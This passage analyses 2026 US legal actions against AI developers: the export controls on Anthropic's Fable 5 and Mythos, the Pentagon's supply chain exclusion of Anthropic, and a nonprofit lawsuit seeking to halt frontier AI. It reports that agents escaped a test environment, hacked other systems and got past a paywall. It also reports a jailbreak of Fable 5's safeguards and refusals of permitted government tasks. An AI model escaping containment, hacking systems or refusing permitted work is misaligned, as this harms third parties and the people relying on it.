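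Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd to cite this provision for a ban that also applied to Canadians and Japanese, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

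The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up through a third country. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That is a recognisable diversion risk and a reason to examine Anthropic's list of Mythos partners, but it is much less obviously a reason to take Fable away from everyone in South Korea.

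The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had first followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require. If the section does require that process and Commerce did not follow it, the order would conflict with the statute whether or not AI access counts as an export.

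### What the jailbreak proved

The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Both sides accept this but disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic reacted.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns.

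Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the technique "essentially" consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the government had provided only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. The company does seem to have refused to pull the model voluntarily, as Politico reported, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

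By 30 June Anthropic had tested its claim that the jailbreak was minor by asking other models to do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

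This comparison is strong evidence about the examples in the report. It does not answer the officials' broader claim, because if the technique unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, a few easy examples would understate the danger. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only some of the harmless requests that Fable's cautious classifiers block as a safety margin, and none of the dangerous tasks. It also says that researchers from CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this, but the officials who spoke to Fox Business offered no test results, and Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence.

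Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it causes more false alarms on ordinary programming work.

The law did not oblige Commerce to settle any of this before acting. Section 744.22(b), the power that could shut a model down, applies where there is an "unacceptable risk", but it sets no benchmark and requires no safeguard test or comparison with rival models. The voluntary scheme of 2 June did call for a classified benchmark with a defined threshold. The House members had asked in June for the technical evaluations behind the decision, and had asked whether Commerce held every model to the same standard. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He insisted that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of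 the risks of spreading the model.

Without a fixed, published test, it is also hard to check whether the order had other motives. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't show that Commerce acted out of spite, since Amazon did make its report and OpenAI soon faced a request to limit GPT-5.6.

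### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order rested on the assumption that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. Whether it does depends on what the foreigner receives, and there are three possibilities.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, and a customer in Paris never receives them. A control on weights would stop Anthropic from sending them abroad and would affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that some of these employees might be needed to fix the safeguards.

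The government once had a rule of this kind. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, best known for limiting how many advanced chips could go to each country. The rule also created a new classification number, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with easier terms for companies from close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown and Reddie say, more cautiously, that BIS does not enforce it.

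Even in full force, the Diffusion Rule would not have justified the June order. As Mayer Brown notes, it covered weights and not models, so a foreign customer could have queried Fable without permission. It would have been the natural rule to invoke if Chinese hackers had tried to copy Mythos's weights. By dropping the rule, the administration gave up the control that best fitted the technology, and a year later it had to stretch a general one.

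The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the instructions themselves might be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received them. This avoids the problem that the model's weights never move.

Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons. A student's corrected essay, for example, is not technology for making a controlled item. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that the safeguards were so unreliable that only a complete ban would keep dangerous answers from foreign users. The seriousness of the jailbreak would then matter a great deal in law. But Lutnick did not make this argument. He restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular outputs or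 identifying any controlled item that the models would help someone build.

**Access itself.** This theory is the broadest and the closest to the letter. To apply it to users in the United States, the government needs the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country (15 C.F.R. 734.13(b)). For example, if an American engineer shows a Chinese colleague in California the design of a controlled machine, the design counts as exported to China.

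The rule applies only to a "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A Fable user sees answers but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch".

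For users abroad, the question is whether Anthropic sends the model out of the country, and BIS's own past advice weakens the government's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export, provided the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

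The government's best answer to this is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers, so access might release some of the technology after all. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a release.

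The analogy is good for foreigners in the United States but weaker for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. The distillation argument is too broad. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it might justify limits on heavy users or checks on suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to block foreigners who use Fable only occasionally.

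Even if the models were controlled technology, Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 falls outside the regulations because it was published. Section 734.7 excludes published software, meaning software that is widely available to the public. Fable 5 was on general sale, so this argument is plausible, according to Harvard Law Review. It would not work for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It also conflicts with Anthropic's strongest argument, that users receive only answers, because it treats the model itself as something the public received. Lawyers may argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, so the conflict is not fatal. The exclusion applies more clearly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

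Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the 1977 emergency statute from the tariff case. But that statute protects "informational materials" from control, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Together, the arguments suggest that Commerce probably could not treat ordinary use of Fable as an export under the existing rules. It had a much better case for controlling the weights, but nobody had proposed to export them.

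### Why the courts did not decide

A weak legal argument can survive if nobody can properly challenge it in court. People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges strike down unlawful or poorly reasoned decisions. ECRA exempts most Commerce actions under it from that Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821).

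A company can still bring a challenge on two grounds, that the government violated the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers. The second is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a US export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that such a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition, and found that the company had not done so.

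The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply here, which weakens the effect of *Loper Bright*, because the Supreme Court based judges' duty to interpret statutes for themselves on that Act. A judge might therefore agree with the Harvard Law Review about the meaning of "release" and still leave Lutnick's order in place because Commerce's reading was wrong but not plainly wrong. Export control law was an awkward fit for Anthropic's models, but it gave the government unusual protection against being overruled in court.

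One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, filing *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is a US company with employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials that the government could not block.

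Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so the court never ruled on whether access to a model is an export. The next plaintiff may have the same problem, because Commerce can withdraw a letter as quickly as it sends one, and a lawsuit that takes months can outlast the order it challenges.

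### Bills that would define the power

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. He came close to officially admitting that export controls back the voluntary framework, which strengthens the case that informal pressure on AI companies depends on formal powers. The following month, a group of senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

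The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the narrowest question by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent computing time on advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Congress did not think BIS already had this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. Even if the bill had been law at the time of the June order, BIS would still have needed to show that the model was a controlled item, and the bill sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before BIS intervenes.

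The FRONTIER Act is much more ambitious. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Obernolte and co-sponsor Scott Franklin had signed the June letter to Lutnick. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

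The FRONTIER Act would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights, respond to incidents, and decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The bill also provides for licensed independent organisations to check developers' work, and gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, after public comment.

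It would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the threshold as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic had asked for something similar. In an essay published days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

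The June order would have been difficult to justify under this test. The jailbreak posed no catastrophic risk by Anthropic's account. It might have by the government's, because a working cyber weapon can do a billion dollars of damage, but Lutnick would still have had to explain why the harm was imminent. He would also have had less reason to single out foreigners. Export controls are designed for cases where the dangerous person is foreign, so the June letter left an American criminal legally free to use Fable. The letter also did not address the risk that a model might exceed its instructions, which does not depend on the user's nationality. The FRONTIER Act's threshold depends on the size of the harm, so it could apply to a model that helped someone make a virus, or perhaps to one that escaped its developer's control.

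## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as a supply chain risk

Three months before the export order, the Department of War acted against Anthropic under a national security law about what federal agencies buy. Export controls keep sound American products from reaching the wrong people, while supply chain law protects the government from unsound products, typically ones in which a foreign intelligence service has hidden a flaw. In this case, the department treated an American developer as the risk and its safety restrictions as the flaw.

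### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these prohibitions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Department raised no security objection at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July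 2025.

That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department held that commanders, not a supplier, decide which lawful operations to carry out. This was a reasonable concern, especially if, as Under Secretary Emil Michael said, Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception.

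In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

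Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Within two days the Department's chief information officer had given staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and ordered them to write the prohibition into supplier contracts.

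On 4 March Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### The law on risky suppliers

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The one that has so far survived in court is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. 4713. It lets the head of an agency refuse to buy from a supplier, and stop the agency's contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. The procedure, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets it out, is as follows:

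1. The agency head notifies the supplier and gives it a chance to respond. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, this step can come afterwards, as soon as practicable.
2. The agency head finds in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk.
3. The agency head also finds in writing that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available", and specifies the kinds of purchasing action that the agency may take.
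4. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court may review the action.

Hegseth invoked the urgency exception, so Anthropic had no chance to respond before the exclusion took effect.

The case turned mainly on how Congress defined "supply chain risk". Each part of the definition matters:

- **"The risk that any person may".** The agency does not have to show that anything has happened yet. Congress also did not limit the threat to foreigners or enemies, so an American company can qualify.
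- **"Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data".** These are the specific acts that Congress listed. Only the second mentions malice.
- **"Or otherwise manipulate".** This catch-all could cover any control over a product, or only control that resembles the listed acts.
- **"The design, integrity, manufacturing" and so on, through to "retirement".** The list covers a product's whole life, so it plausibly includes training a new version of a model.
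- **"So as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate".** The act must affect the product's function, use or operation. If a model refuses a task because of its training, its developer has arguably "denied" a function.

### The ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the catch-all broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, and in that sense controls what customers can do with the product. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic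 does it".

Anthropic argued that it had no back door or "kill switch" with which to interfere with Claude once the Department was running it. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also decided three other disputes in the government's favour:

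- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's main contractors.
- **Late notice.** Any error was harmless because the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth considered and rejected the company's objections on 3 June. For similar reasons the judges rejected a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of due process.
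- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but the judges found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because Congress had listed it with sabotage and malicious functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Courthouse News.

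Henderson's reading better explains why Congress listed sabotage separately, since "manipulate" as the majority reads it already includes sabotage. The majority can point to the words "any person", an odd choice if Congress had only enemies in mind. But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading all of them arguably meet the definition. The remaining protection for suppliers is that exclusion must be necessary and no milder measure would work, and the judges accepted Hegseth's findings on both with little scrutiny. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, similarly complains that the ruling treats an openly stated licensing condition like a hostile act.

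### The designation that failed

Hegseth also designated Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which applies only to the Department. Congress wrote it after senators became concerned in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Anthropic challenged this designation in San Francisco, where Lin blocked it temporarily on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August.

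| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Less intrusive measures | Secretary must find none reasonably available | Agency head must find none reasonably available |
| Court | Ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
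| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one. The Department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The Department's rules also required its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead.

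The two cases come close to an experiment on how much the choice of statute matters. The same Secretary acted against the same company, relying largely on the same four-page memo from Michael, and lost under the narrow statute but won under the broad one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252. However, the statutes' wording cannot fully explain the difference, because Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds that would apply under either law.

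On free speech, the courts disagreed about the Department's motive. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the government's words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also gave weight to the timing, because the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence, since Hegseth had set the deadline and threatened the designation before that refusal.

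The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the contract term, which fits the deadline well. That explanation fits less well with what government lawyers told Lin, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, because signing the contract would not have removed such a concern.

Lin was also judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in statute. Punishment is easier to infer from a ban on unrelated private business than from a decision about military purchases.

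The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from 18 August about Hesai, a company the Department had labelled a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to notify a company before labelling it a security risk, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. On 13 October, Anthropic cited the apparent conflict when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that an American company now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

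The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in effect.

### Evidence without a model test

Neither statute requires an agency to test a product before excluding its supplier, and the Department did not base its determination on a test of Claude. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued instead that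 Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

The Department already had a way to look for tampering. Before it approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks. The government did not explain to Lin why these tests would miss a harmful change. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) does report that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could indeed pass ordinary tests. But the same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect.

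This left trust as the main difference between Anthropic and its competitors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer on a "very real prospect of new red lines". The D.C. Circuit relied on two kinds of incident to support the Department's doubts.

The first was that Claude had refused tasks for government users, including some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin gave this little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

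The second incident followed the US operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a software company, and the operation as the one against Maduro. Michael wrote that this made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

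These incidents show that Anthropic restricts its models and asks how customers use them, but they are weak evidence that it would sabotage a model. However, the D.C. Circuit did not require evidence of likely sabotage under section 4713, because the ordinary restrictions were enough to create the risk.

A propensity evaluation would have addressed the Department's concern more directly. Testers could have given Claude Gov a range of lawful military tasks, counted its refusals, and compared the results with those of earlier versions and rival models. A low refusal rate would have made it harder to claim that Claude might fail in an operation, and a high one would have given Hegseth a much stronger case.

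### What supply chain law leaves out

Supply chain law treats the supplier as the threat, because the supplier can cause harm by interfering with what the government has bought. It does not matter much whether the supplier's restrictions are sensible. Neither court had to decide whether Amodei was right that Claude is too unreliable to choose human targets, though if he was, removing the restriction could get people killed. The definition also requires a "person" who manipulates the product, so it would be hard to apply to a model that exceeded its instructions because of an accident in training, unless the training itself counts as manipulation, as the majority's broad reading might allow.

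A model's hacking ability is also irrelevant under the law. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began using Mythos, Anthropic's most dangerous model, in April. The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, so the Department was still treating Anthropic as a security risk at the time. Lin thought such collaboration was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

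Supply chain law also lets an agency head decide what the agency buys and what its contractors use on its work, but not whether a company can sell a product to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public while the exclusion was in force, and the government had to use export law to restrict it. Government lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

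The exclusion's commercial effects can reach further than its legal ones. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the February announcements, worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that losing all federal and military contractor business could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it described the possible harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

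Anthropic's revenue did grow that spring, although Lin's injunction was by then protecting it from the broader bans. Contractors still have reason to be cautious after September. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That would go beyond what the Department can legally require, but a contractor that uses Claude for only some customers has to keep that work separate from the rest.

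## The consumer protection suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop them from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are in effect suing the companies for putting too few restrictions on their models, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for putting on too many. No government agency is involved in the case. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute that lawyers more often use against false advertising.

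### What the nonprofits allege

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with past incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also describes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents were responsible in every example, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX seems to depend more on what might happen next.

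As evidence of future harm, the plaintiffs quote the companies' own statements. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has warned of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper describes harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are right about the danger and should therefore stop developing frontier AI.

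According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

1. getting AI systems to improve themselves recursively
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

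They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that damage public health or interfere with other people's use of their property.

No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to questions, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

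### How the Unfair Competition Law works

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice violates the law if it fits any one of these three adjectives, which lawyers call prongs.

- **Unlawful.** A business practice that breaks some other law also breaks this one. Plaintiffs can even borrow laws that they could not enforce directly. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law on such sales gave private groups no right to sue.
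- **Unfair.** A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California's courts disagree about the test in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to victims against the company's reasons, some ask whether the practice offends a policy that the legislature has already declared, and some apply the federal test described below.
- **Fraudulent.** A practice counts if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

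The state's Attorney General and various local prosecutors can sue. Almost anyone else could too until 2004, when voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. That requirement is awkward for the four advocacy groups, whose concern is that AI could end the world. They respond that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

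That may well be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The work had to respond to a threat to the association's mission, and preparing the lawsuit did not count. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held that a group of anti-abortion doctors could not gain the right to sue over a drug just by spending money to oppose it. The nonprofits therefore have good reason to prefer a state court.

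A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and recover money the company took from them, but cannot get damages. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation. A judge decides the case without a jury. The lack of damages hardly matters for the nonprofits, since they are asking for an injunction.

### Whether the statute can reach a future catastrophe

A court may issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. This wording helps the plaintiffs because a judge does not have to wait for a disaster. But the plaintiffs still have to show that what the companies propose to do would be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, which is much easier for some of the five practices than for others.

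Hacking is the easiest case, because California already makes it a crime to access a computer system without permission. But the crime requires a person to act "knowingly". OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, and an agent is not a person. This defence gets weaker with every incident, because a company that keeps running agents in the same way after they have repeatedly broken into other people's systems can hardly say that the next break-in was a surprise.

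No California statute forbids building artificial general intelligence or a system that improves itself, so to stop either one the plaintiffs need public nuisance or the unfair prong. Their best precedent may be the lead paint litigation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was harmful. This would explain why the plaintiffs collected so many warnings from executives as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. But lead paint had been poisoning children for decades by the time of that ruling. Courts in other states have been wary of extending nuisance law to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that had marketed opioids.

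Judges sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, but they usually want to be fairly sure that it will. Amodei's 25% is very high by the standards of ordinary product safety, but it is an estimate about the future of AI as a whole. A judge couldn't use it to work out how likely Anthropic's next model is to cause a disaster, or how far the risk would fall if five American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued. Altman's remark is even weaker evidence, because it dates from the year OpenAI began and isn't about a particular product. The plaintiffs would do better with the companies' internal safety tests, which they could demand if the case gets far enough.

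The companies also have a good argument that a judge should not decide the question. California courts can decline to hear a claim under this statute if it would require them to settle a complicated question of economic policy. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court also held that judges may not call conduct unfair if the legislature has permitted it. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the companies could argue that the legislature considered frontier AI and chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs could reply that *Cel-Tech* protects only conduct that a law clearly permits, and that requiring a developer to publish a safety plan does not permit it to lose control of a model. The plaintiffs have the better argument about *Cel-Tech*, but the companies probably have the better one about whether a judge should set AI policy.

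A judge would also have to write an order that the companies could follow. An order to stop hacking other people's computers would be fairly clear, and the judge could add requirements about how developers isolate agents during tests. An order to stop developing frontier AI would have to define frontier AI, and the judge would have to keep revising the definition. If the plaintiffs win anything, a narrow order about agents seems much more likely than a halt to frontier development.

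### State suits over what OpenAI told its users

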